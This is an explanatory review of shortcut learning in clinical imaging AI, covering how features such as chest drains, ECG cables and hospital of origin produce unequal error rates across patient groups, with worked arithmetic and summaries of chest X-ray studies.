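# Shortcut learning and unequal error rates across patient groups in clinical AI

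## What shortcut learning is, and why a model can serve one group worse

In clinical AI, shortcut learning means that a diagnostic model relies on something that accompanied a disease in its training data but isn't a sign of it. A well-documented example is the detection of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain into the chest. Several detectors trained on hospital X-rays respond to the drain, so they perform well on patients who already have one but poorly on untreated patients, who still need the diagnosis.

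If a feature that the model uses as a shortcut is more common in some patient groups than in others, the model can also make more errors in some groups than in others. A patient group here means patients who share a recorded attribute, such as sex, age band, race or insurance type. Models also serve some groups worse for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, and much of the difficulty of auditing them is telling the different causes apart.

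### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. Its toy example is a network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. The first test could not reveal this, since classifying by position or by shape gave the same answers. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. It could then make reasonably good predictions from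 how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

In medical imaging, "shortcut" often refers to the feature itself. A feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease, and the model relies on it. A drain that appears in half of the images does no harm if the model's predictions would be the same without it.

A shortcut such as the drain can also work at a new hospital. Drains are associated with pneumothorax wherever doctors use them to treat it, so the detector might score well at a second hospital. Testing it on patients without a drain reveals the fault.

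### How an image classifier works, and why training rewards shortcuts

Most models in this field have an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called the embedding, and a classification head, which turns the embedding into a prediction (Müller and Berens, 2026, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*). In DenseNet-121, a network that many chest X-ray studies use, the embedding has 1,024 numbers. A simple head multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The model classifies a case as positive if the score reaches a chosen decision threshold.

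Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and the head to minimize the average loss. The usual loss for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

Training loss doesn't distinguish signs of disease from signs of treatment, so a model can lower its loss by using chest drains to detect pneumothorax. Suppose that half of the training images show a pneumothorax, that 75% of those contain a drain, and that 75% of the images without a pneumothorax contain none. A model that gives every image a score of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. A model that ignores the lungs and gives 0.75 to images with a drain and 0.25 to the rest has an average loss of 0.56. The drain can even help a model that already uses the appearance of the lung. Drains are three times as common in images with a pneumothorax, so when the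 lung's appearance leaves some doubt, the presence or absence of a drain usually shifts the odds in the right direction.

More data does not fix this by itself, because a larger collection from the same hospitals contains the same correlations. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. Foundation models, large encoders trained once on many images and then reused, do not fix it either. Kina and Petersen (2026) point out in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that if the drain is identifiable from the image and correlates with the label, nothing in training discourages a head on top of such an encoder from using it.

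### The basic error measures

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, and a model with a fixed threshold:

| | Model calls positive | Model calls negative |
|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 80 | 20 |
| Disease absent | 90 | 810 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model classifies as positive, here 80%. The remaining 20% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the model classifies as positive, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Lowering the threshold can raise sensitivity and the false positive rate but cannot lower either.

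The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, and it does not depend on a threshold. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 matches guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the model tends to rank healthy cases above diseased ones. A good AUROC in every group does not guarantee equal error rates. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that two groups with the same AUROC will differ in both sensitivity and false positive rate if they share a threshold and one group's scores run higher overall. A group gap, meaning a difference in performance between patient groups, is therefore always specific to a stated measure.

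*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained on a large public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether it had one. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients already being treated, who are at much less risk.

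Untreated pneumothoraces may be smaller and therefore harder to see, but size alone cannot explain the errors of one detector tested in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021). The study used 3,062 images from a Munich hospital, with notes on both pneumothorax size and chest tubes. Tubes appeared in 74.9% of the images with a pneumothorax on one side and in 12.7% of the images with none. The detector, which was trained on public images, could not tell pneumothorax without a tube from healthy lungs with a tube, whatever the size of the pneumothorax.

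Kina and Petersen built training data with the 75% proportions of the calculation above. They then tested models separately on aligned cases, where the drain points to the right answer, and misaligned cases, where it points to the wrong one. Averaged over ten training runs, a standard model reached an AUROC of 0.995 on the aligned cases and 0.226 on the misaligned ones. The test set had only 100 images and the correlation was artificial, though the one in the Munich images was, if anything, stronger.

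### Other reasons why a group can fare worse

The drain studies above compare images with and without a drain, not patient groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) later traced much of a gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection to drains. However, a shortcut is only one possible cause when an auditor finds a gap between groups.

Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, offer a useful way to sort the others. They split a model's expected squared error in a group into three terms:

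expected error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the difference between the best possible prediction and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Irreducible error is the error that remains even for the best possible model, because the image does not contain enough information to determine the answer.

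Too few training examples can affect only bias and variance. A group that makes up 5% of the training data contributes about 5% of the average loss, so a model that cannot fit both groups will fit the majority. A more flexible model could fit both, but may have too few examples of the smaller group to learn from. The effect varies between studies. Petersen and colleagues cite work by Larrazabal and colleagues in which chest X-ray models did better on whichever sex had the larger share of the training data. In Petersen and colleagues' own study of Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, a larger share of women slightly improved results for both women and men.

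Less accurate labels for one group can be hard to notice. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the example of software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and handles some languages less well than others. Across eleven pairings of a dataset with a patient attribute, they relabelled a random quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered and on the original labels, and tested both on clean data. Where a classifier could easily predict the group from the image, as with age, sex and race on chest X-rays, accuracy tended to fall for the mislabelled group and hardly at all for the other. Where the group was hard to predict, they found no significant fall, because the correct labels of one group largely made up for the errors in the other. An auditor would not normally have clean data, and if the test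 labels contain the same systematic errors as the training labels, testing won't reveal the harm to accuracy.

A disease can also be harder to see in one group, which raises the irreducible error for that group. Larrazabal and colleagues found that even models trained only on women detected pneumothorax less well in women than in men. In 2023, Petersen and colleagues took this as a sign that the task itself may be harder in women, and suggested breast tissue, which overlies the lungs on a frontal X-ray, as a possible reason. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) cites experiments that point instead to peculiarities of the datasets. A year after suggesting the anatomical explanation, Petersen co-authored a study by Olesen and colleagues that offered a strong alternative, attributing much of the same gap to chest drains.

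The last candidate explanation is that the groups have a different mix of disease. Two groups can carry the same label at different severities, as *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) discusses. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' hip fracture model had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures, so its sensitivity would be lower in a group with more subtle fractures, even if it used no shortcut and treated members of every group the same way. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem by sampling the same combinations of finding and label for every demographic group before comparing them, but this does not equalise severity within a finding.

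A gap alone does not show which of these causes produced it, and several can operate together. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) present pairs of medical examples in which one source of bias is acceptable and the other is not. They argue that nobody could distinguish the two examples in a pair using only the observed data. Doing so requires knowing how the hospital referred, scanned and labelled its patients.

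### When age or sex is medical information

A drain is plainly not a sign of a collapsed lung, but it is less clear whether a model should ignore patient attributes. Breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that could not use such facts might make worse predictions for everyone.

Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the model at work in an unbiased setting and asking whether the link between a patient attribute and the disease would still hold. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would still hold, so a model reading brain scans should use age. Their contrasting example is a model that predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions. If racial groups differ in their access to dermatologists, differences in prevalence between those groups in the training data partly reflect who got an appointment, and the model should not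 apply those differences to new patients.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, hold that an attribute such as age can affect a model in both ways at once. They therefore define shortcut learning as an effect of the attribute that harms fairness without considerably improving performance, and they built a test around this definition. An auditor can apply it without first working out exactly how age and the disease are related. However, the user must decide how much improvement is "considerable" and choose a measure of fairness beforehand, so two hospitals could reasonably disagree about the same model. Brown and colleagues are stricter about attributes that have no known link to disease risk or are social constructs, and regard any use of them as likely to be a shortcut.

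Even legitimate use of a trait such as sex can make a model less accurate for unusual patients. A model that relies heavily on sex may miss breast cancer in a man, although using sex improves its average performance.

### The chest X-ray collections behind most studies

Much of the evidence comes from three public collections of American chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 images of emergency patients, taken at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*). *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) reports 65,379 patients in the collection. NIH ChestX-ray14, from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain problem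 in this collection. The third, CheXpert, comes from Stanford, and Lotfinia and colleagues used 157,865 of its images.

Race data are available for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert but not for ChestX-ray14, where Lotfinia and colleagues could compare only sex and age groups. Researchers obtain race for MIMIC-CXR by linking patients to MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and for CheXpert from a later release called CheXpert Plus. Lotfinia and colleagues also warn against pooling data from the different hospitals. In their test data, all 552 Hispanic or Latino patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so a difference between race groups in the combined data could instead be a difference between hospitals.

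In all three collections, software extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports. Johnson and colleagues checked the MIMIC-CXR labels against 687 reports that a radiologist had labelled by hand. The software identified 99.5% of the reports that mentioned pneumothorax, and 94.5% of those it flagged were correct. For "no finding", only 38% of the reports it flagged were correct. That figure rests on 30 true cases in a sample chosen to contain plenty of disease, so the label is probably more reliable in ordinary use. Its errors still matter for fairness because some audits use this label to measure the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients whom a model calls healthy. The labels also omit any disease that the radiologist missed, which the check could not detect because it compared them with the reports and not the images.

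## How a non-clinical feature becomes a gap in error rates

A shortcut can produce a gap in error rates between patient groups in three ways. The model may rely on a neutral feature, such as a chest drain, that is more common in one group. It may rely on features that identify the hospital or scanner, if the disease is more common at some sites than at others and the groups attend different sites. Or it may detect the patient's age, sex or race in the image and use it as evidence about the disease.

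### Devices, hospitals and patient attributes

Suppose a larger share of men than women with a pneumothorax already have a drain when they are X-rayed. A detector that relies on drains will then find a larger share of the men's pneumothoraces, even if it cannot tell men from women.

The hospital an image comes from can serve as a shortcut when disease prevalence differs between hospitals. Suppose 30% of the training images from one hospital show the disease, compared with 5% from another, and the model can tell the two hospitals' images apart. If an image has lung findings that are five times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, the odds of disease at the first hospital rise from 30:70 to 150:70, a probability of 68%. At the second, they rise from 5:95 to 25:95, or 21%. With a threshold of 50%, the model classifies the same findings as positive at the first hospital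 and negative at the second. If one patient group mostly attends the second hospital, the model will miss a larger share of that group's cases.

Kina and Petersen argue that ordinary training produces this behaviour by default. Training tends to match a model's average score to the prevalence of disease in the training data, separately for patients with and without the shortcut. The model therefore starts from a different estimate of disease in each set of patients. When they tested a model that relied on drains on a balanced test set, its scores were too high for patients with a drain and too low for patients without one.

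An attribute such as sex can play the same part as the hospital if the image reveals it. Jones and Glocker express this with a standard identity, in which x is the image, y the diagnosis and a the patient's group:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x), summed over all groups a

The last factor is the probability that the patient belongs to group a, given the image. If the image makes the group obvious, this factor is close to 1 for the true group and close to 0 for the others, so the model can in effect learn a separate rule for each group. If the image contains no information about the group, the model applies the same weighted average of the rules to every patient. Jones and Glocker measured how well classifiers could predict patient groups from different kinds of image. For sex, the AUROC was at least 0.98 on two chest X-ray datasets, but 0.72 on one set of skin images and 0.64 on one set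 of retinal photographs. For white versus non-white patients, it was about 0.94 and 0.95 on the X-ray datasets. Chest X-rays therefore contain enough information for a model to use sex or race, although these results don't show that models do so.

Brown and colleagues demonstrated the effect with age and pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. In their original training data, patients with an effusion were on average about three years older than patients without one. The researchers widened the difference to 11.2 years by removing some older patients without an effusion and some younger patients with one. They also made a balanced version in which age no longer predicted the disease. Among models whose embeddings contained similar amounts of information about age, the disparity in error rates averaged 47% per decade of life after training on the biased data and 1.6% after training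 on the balanced data. Training on the biased data also gave a slightly higher AUROC than training on the original data (0.901 against 0.882), so this overall measure did not reveal the disparity.

### How large the gap will be

When the shortcut is a device or a hospital, simple arithmetic gives the size of the gap in error rates if the model's classifications depend only on the disease and the shortcut. That condition means, for example, that a man and a woman who both have a pneumothorax and a drain must have the same chance of a positive result, as must a man and a woman who both have a pneumothorax but no drain.

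Let q be the share of a group's ill patients who show the shortcut. Let s₁ be the model's sensitivity in patients with the shortcut and s₀ its sensitivity in patients without it. The group's overall sensitivity is the weighted average of the two:

sensitivity = q × s₁ + (1 − q) × s₀ = s₀ + q × (s₁ − s₀)

Only q differs between groups A and B, so subtracting one group's sensitivity from the other's leaves

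sensitivity gap = (q_A − q_B) × (s₁ − s₀)

The gap in sensitivity between two groups equals the difference in how often their patients with the disease show the shortcut feature, multiplied by how much the feature changes sensitivity. The gap in false positive rates has the same form, with the feature's frequency and its effect on the false positive rate both measured in patients without the disease.

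A hypothetical pneumothorax detector has a sensitivity of 95% when there is a drain and 60% when there is none, with false positive rates of 40% and 5%. Both rates are 35 points higher with a drain, so the gap between men and women in each rate is 35% of the difference in their drain rates. Olesen and colleagues report that among labelled NIH patients with a pneumothorax, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women had a drain. The detector would have a sensitivity of 77.3% in these men and 75.0% in these women, a gap of 2.3 points. They also report that among labelled CheXpert patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. The detector's false positive rate would be 2.9 points higher in these men than in these women.

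These two gaps come from different datasets, so they do not describe one hospital. In CheXpert, 50.5% of men and 50.2% of women with a pneumothorax had a drain. The same detector would therefore have a sensitivity gap of only 0.1 points in that dataset, but a false positive gap of 2.9 points. An auditor who compared only sensitivity would miss the false positive gap.

Differences between hospitals can produce large gaps in error rates when patient groups differ in where they go for care. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% at one site and 60% at another. If 80% of group A's ill patients attend the first site and the rest attend the second, the group's sensitivity is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. If only 30% of group B's ill patients attend the first site, its sensitivity is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%. The gap is 15 points, even though the model is equally sensitive for both groups at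 each site. When the shortcut is the group attribute itself, everyone in one group has it and nobody in the other does, so the gap between the groups equals the full difference in sensitivity between patients with and without the attribute.

Lotfinia and colleagues compared false positive rates between race groups in 117 chest X-ray models, each with a single threshold. In data combined across hospitals, the group with the highest rate had a median of 21 more false positives per 100 unaffected images than the group with the lowest. The difference was 12 within MIMIC-CXR and 6 within CheXpert. Much of the combined difference therefore seems to reflect where the patients came from, although the study did not test whether the models used the hospital as a shortcut. The AUROC results are harder to interpret. Race differences were significant in 40 models in the combined data and in none within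 either hospital, but the median difference was no smaller in MIMIC-CXR (0.060) than in the combined data (0.059). The smaller number of patients at each hospital may explain the loss of significance.

### When the simple formula fails

Real models will rarely meet the formula's condition exactly. Social scientists have long used a more general version, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) sets out. It splits a difference between two populations into a part due to their different characteristics and a part due to different outcomes among people with the same characteristics. For sensitivity and a single shortcut, it becomes:

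sensitivity gap = (q_A − q_B) × (s₁ − s₀ in group B) + q_A × (gap among patients with the shortcut) + (1 − q_A) × (gap among patients without it)

The first term is the simple formula again. The other two cover everything else that makes the model more accurate for one group, such as better labels or disease that is easier to see.

Even an exact split does not prove that the shortcut caused the first term. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) points out that the traditional decomposition, by design, does not answer a causal question. For example, if doctors mainly drain large pneumothoraces, and large ones are easier to see, a model that ignored drains would still be more sensitive in patients who had them. The formula would then attribute the gap to the drain, although severity caused it. An auditor needs separate evidence that the drain itself changes the model's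 predictions.

### The gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection

Research on the best-documented link between a device and a gap in error rates between groups began with an unexplained difference between the sexes. For *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks on NIH images from men only, from women only and from mixtures of the two. They used the same number of images per disease for both sexes and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data. Performance fell for whichever sex was missing from the training data. When a sex supplied only 25% of the training images, average performance for that sex across the diseases was also significantly worse than after balanced training. Balanced training worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex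 alone. The general pattern also held in CheXpert and with two other network designs.

Balancing the data did not remove every gap, however, and women still fared worse on pneumothorax in the NIH images. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested whether breast tissue was responsible. They used one image per patient, so that people with dozens of X-rays would not dominate, and trained models on 0%, 50% or 100% women. At every ratio, pneumothorax detection was better in men on NIH but better in women on CheXpert. A fixed anatomical disadvantage should have affected the same sex in both datasets. They also cropped the bottom two fifths of every image to remove the breasts. Performance dropped slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained.

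Weng and colleagues then trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from NIH, whichever dataset the models were trained on. They concluded that unknown features of the datasets caused the gap. In hindsight, a drain shortcut could produce this result, because a model can learn to use drains at either hospital, but the size of the gap depends on the drain rates among the test patients.

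Olesen and colleagues used nearly the same set-up to look for the missing factor. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on ten random splits of each dataset, with one image per patient and equal numbers of men and women. They held out the images that already had drain labels, which were 3,543 NIH images with a pneumothorax and 972 CheXpert images with and without one. They then used slice discovery, which meant clustering images by the model's embeddings and comparing the worst-predicted clusters with the best. These clusters differed notably in the share of images with a drain. Among patients with a pneumothorax, the model also gave higher scores to images with a drain, in both datasets and both sexes. In CheXpert, the same was true of patients without a pneumothorax.

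When drains appeared at their natural rates in the labelled CheXpert images, the AUROC differed significantly between men and women (p < 0.001). When the researchers equalised drain rates between the sexes in the test set, the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They attributed a large part of the previously reported gap to drains.

The drain rates also fit the reversal that Weng and colleagues found. In NIH, men with a pneumothorax were more likely than women with one to have a drain, which would make their disease easier for the model to detect. In CheXpert, the clear difference was among patients without a pneumothorax. Men in that group were more likely than women to have a drain, so more of them would receive misleadingly high scores. The explanation for NIH is incomplete because Olesen and colleagues had no drain labels for NIH patients without a pneumothorax.

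The result warrants caution because the ten splits reuse many of the same patients, and a p-value above 0.1 does not show that the gap had disappeared. The best and worst clusters also differed in which other diseases the patients had. Olesen and colleagues did not investigate this difference further because balancing the drains seemed to account for most of the gap.

The drain labels are another weakness. Two people without medical training labelled 3,709 NIH images, and the study kept only the 3,543 where both were certain (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023, *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*). The labels seem reasonably good, since a drain detector trained on them reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on separate images labelled by a radiologist. But leaving out doubtful images can distort the drain rates. Fewer than half of the pneumothorax patients in this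 sample had a drain, compared with 80% in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' NIH sample.

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues explain in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) that two data science students did the labelling for CheXpert. The students continued until they had 300 images with both a pneumothorax and a drain, and discarded images on which they could not agree. The rates of about 50% among ill patients therefore come from a sample assembled for an experiment and may not match the rates at Stanford.

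Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also found a difference between the sexes that drains cannot easily explain. They built one test set in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and another in which none did, while patients without a pneumothorax had no drain in either. Drain rates therefore could not differ between the sexes within either disease group. The AUROC was still higher overall for women, though the study did not report a significance test. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant sex difference in AUROC in either NIH or CheXpert for any of the findings they tested, but they used different models and sampling, and their tests could have missed a small gap. Drains are a well-supported explanation for the gap in Olesen and colleagues' experiment, but the gap itself seems to depend on how researchers select the images.

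Olesen and colleagues also found a possible new shortcut for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. After noticing ECG cables in many images, they labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters:

| | Images with ECG cables, best cluster | Images with ECG cables, worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis present | 99% | 50% |
| Atelectasis absent | 10% | 95% |

The model did best when cables accompanied the disease and worst when they appeared without it, as expected if it used cables as a shortcut. The researchers suggested that cables might explain differences in atelectasis detection between men and women. They did not report how often each sex had cables or repeat the balancing test, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

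### Misaligned cases bear the harm

For a pneumothorax detector that relies on drains, the misaligned cases are patients with a pneumothorax and no drain, and patients with a drain and no pneumothorax. Olesen and colleagues measured prediction error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's score and the correct label. In CheXpert, predictions were worse for both groups. In NIH, only patients with a pneumothorax had drain labels, and among them predictions were worse for those without a drain.

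The gap between the sexes can make this harm look small. Of 1,000 women with a pneumothorax, 428 would have a drain at the NIH rate for women, and 572 would not. The invented detector would miss 21 of the women with a drain and 229 of those without. Of 1,000 men with a pneumothorax, at the NIH rate for men, it would miss 25 with a drain and 202 without. It would therefore miss 23 more cases per 1,000 in women than in men, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. Within each sex, the miss rate is 35 points higher for patients without a drain, and those patients are equally likely to be missed whether they are men or women.

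False alarms are also concentrated in misaligned cases. At the CheXpert rates, 230 of 1,000 men without a pneumothorax would have a drain, and these men would account for 92 of roughly 130 false positives. They are already receiving treatment, so a false alarm may do them less harm than a missed pneumothorax would do an untreated patient.

The misaligned patients differ with the kind of shortcut. If the model relies on the hospital, they include ill patients at a site where the disease was rare in the training data. If it relies on age, they include young patients with a disease that is more common in older people. A group has a higher error rate when more of its members are misaligned, but the errors still mainly affect those members, not the whole group.

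### Why a shortcut can leave no group gap

The formula multiplies two factors, so the gap is zero whenever either is zero. If men and women had the same drain rates, both among patients with a pneumothorax and among those without, the invented detector would have equal error rates for both sexes, though it would still miss 40% of untreated pneumothoraces.

Another cause can cancel the effect. Suppose untreated pneumothoraces were slightly easier to see in women, so that the detector's sensitivity without a drain was 64% in women and 60% in men. With the NIH drain rates, its overall sensitivity would be 77.3% in both sexes. An audit by sex would show no gap, even though the detector would still depend on drains just as heavily.

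Two recent studies of models trained on X-rays and text found signs of a drain shortcut but small or no differences between the sexes. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six such models in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*. Five were better at detecting pneumothorax when patients with the condition had drains, while differences between the sexes seemed small. However, they measured the drain effect on NIH images and the sex differences on MIMIC-CXR, so drain rates may have differed between the two sets of patients.

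Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, made both comparisons on NIH images, using one of the six models. The AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and it did not differ notably between men and women. With a drain effect that small, the modest difference in drain rates between the sexes would hardly produce a visible gap. The drain labels for patients without a pneumothorax came from software and were unreliable. The software had missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected.

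## List the features a model could be using: hospitals, scanners, devices and markings

An audit for shortcuts starts with a list of everything besides the disease that a model could detect in its input. For chest X-rays, the list includes chest drains and ECG cables, but many features are harder to see, such as the hospital, the scanner or the department that ordered the image. The auditor then checks how strongly each feature is associated with the disease and how evenly the feature is spread across patient groups. Most of the best-known studies of these features showed that a model could detect or use them, but few compared the model's errors between patient groups.

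### Building the list

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) offers a good template. The researchers used image file headers and clinical notes to collect 19 variables besides the fracture itself for X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. Five described the patient: age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall. The other 14 described the hospital's routine, including the scanner model, the department, the technician, the radiation dose, the day of the week and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

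File headers won't record every feature a model could use. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to recognise whether a portable chest X-ray came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. It made no errors on 6,254 test images. The researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images, that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could have used the department as a shortcut within a single hospital.

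An auditor therefore needs to look at the images too. One easy method is to average all the images from each source. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) averaged each of four collections of chest X-rays and found differences in the markers that show left and right, and in the brightness of the image borders. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes AutoQC, a free tool that summarises a chest X-ray dataset and suggests which images to review by hand.

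The scan date belongs on the list even if every image comes from one machine. Bender, Knopp and colleagues point out in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) that sensors wear out and software changes. If a study scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, a model could predict disease from the state of the machine.

### Screening the list with odds ratios

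The odds ratio is a convenient measure of how strongly a feature is associated with the label and with patient group. It is the odds of, say, pneumonia among patients who have the feature divided by the odds among patients who don't. A value of 1 means no association.

Zech and colleagues published the counts needed for an example. Here the feature is the hospital, either Mount Sinai or the NIH Clinical Center:

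| | Mount Sinai | NIH | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with pneumonia | 14,515 of 42,396 (34.2%) | 1,353 of 112,120 (1.2%) | 43 |
| Images of women | 18,993 of 42,383 (44.8%) | 48,780 of 112,120 (43.5%) | 1.05 |
| Images of people over 60 (estimate) | 58% | 22% | 5 |

The first odds ratio is (14,515 / 27,881) ÷ (1,353 / 110,767), or about 43. The last row is an estimate that assumes ages at each hospital follow a bell curve, because the paper gives only the mean ages (63.2 at Mount Sinai and 46.9 at NIH) and the standard deviations.

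The hospital very strongly predicts pneumonia in these data but is almost unrelated to sex, so a model's use of it would be unlikely to cause more errors in women than in men. It could cause unequal error rates across age groups, however, and an auditor who compared only the sexes could miss them.

These odds ratios are only a first screen. The formula for the size of a gap uses the feature's frequency among ill and healthy patients separately, so the auditor should repeat the cross-tabulation for each. If people with and without pneumonia had the same spread of ages at each hospital, Mount Sinai would account for 96.6% of the pneumonia images of people over 60 and 85.3% of the pneumonia images of younger people. Among images without pneumonia, the shares would be 40.3% and 11.9%. If recognising Mount Sinai raised both the model's sensitivity and its false positive rate by 30 percentage points,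 the older group's sensitivity would be 3.4 points higher than the younger group's, and its false positive rate 8.5 points higher. The same calculation for women and men gives differences of less than 0.3 points.

An odds ratio near 1 is also a poor reason to remove a feature from the list. In the hip fracture data, 15 of the 19 variables were significantly associated with fracture. The other four showed no significant association overall, but each was significantly associated with fracture on at least one scanner.

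### Hospitals

Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia detector on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH, then tested it on new images from the same hospitals. The AUROC was 0.931 for the combined test set, but 0.805 for the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 for the NIH images alone. The strong link between hospital and pneumonia helps explain why the combined result was higher.

The combined figure is higher because most of the comparisons it reflects are between images from different hospitals. If one image with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random from the counts in the table, 73% of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so a rule that uses only the hospital ranks them correctly. In 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and the rule ranks them at random. In the remaining 2%, it ranks them incorrectly. That gives an AUROC of about 0.86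 with no information about the lungs, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

This shows how useful the hospital would be to a model. To find out whether networks really exploit it, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was always 5%, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They then tested the resulting models on new patients from the same set and on images from Indiana:

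| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training set, the better the models did at the hospitals they were trained on. But at Indiana, every unbalanced set gave a lower AUROC than the balanced one. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The lowest AUROC, 0.641, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730. Still, the experiment is good evidence of a shortcut, since the researchers designed the training sets to differ only in where the pneumonia cases came from.

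Some of the original difference in prevalence came from the labels. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility, so a model that recognised the hospital could also learn how the software labelled pneumonia there. Zech and colleagues made pneumonia equally common in men and women in the five sets, but did not compare the models' errors between the sexes or any other patient groups.

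This problem was even worse in early COVID-19 detectors. Their developers often took every positive image from one source and every negative from another, which makes the odds ratio between source and diagnosis infinite. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design with 408 positive images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and the NIH collection as negatives. The models did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Valencia images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, failed similarly on images from the first two sources. Simpler networks did no better.

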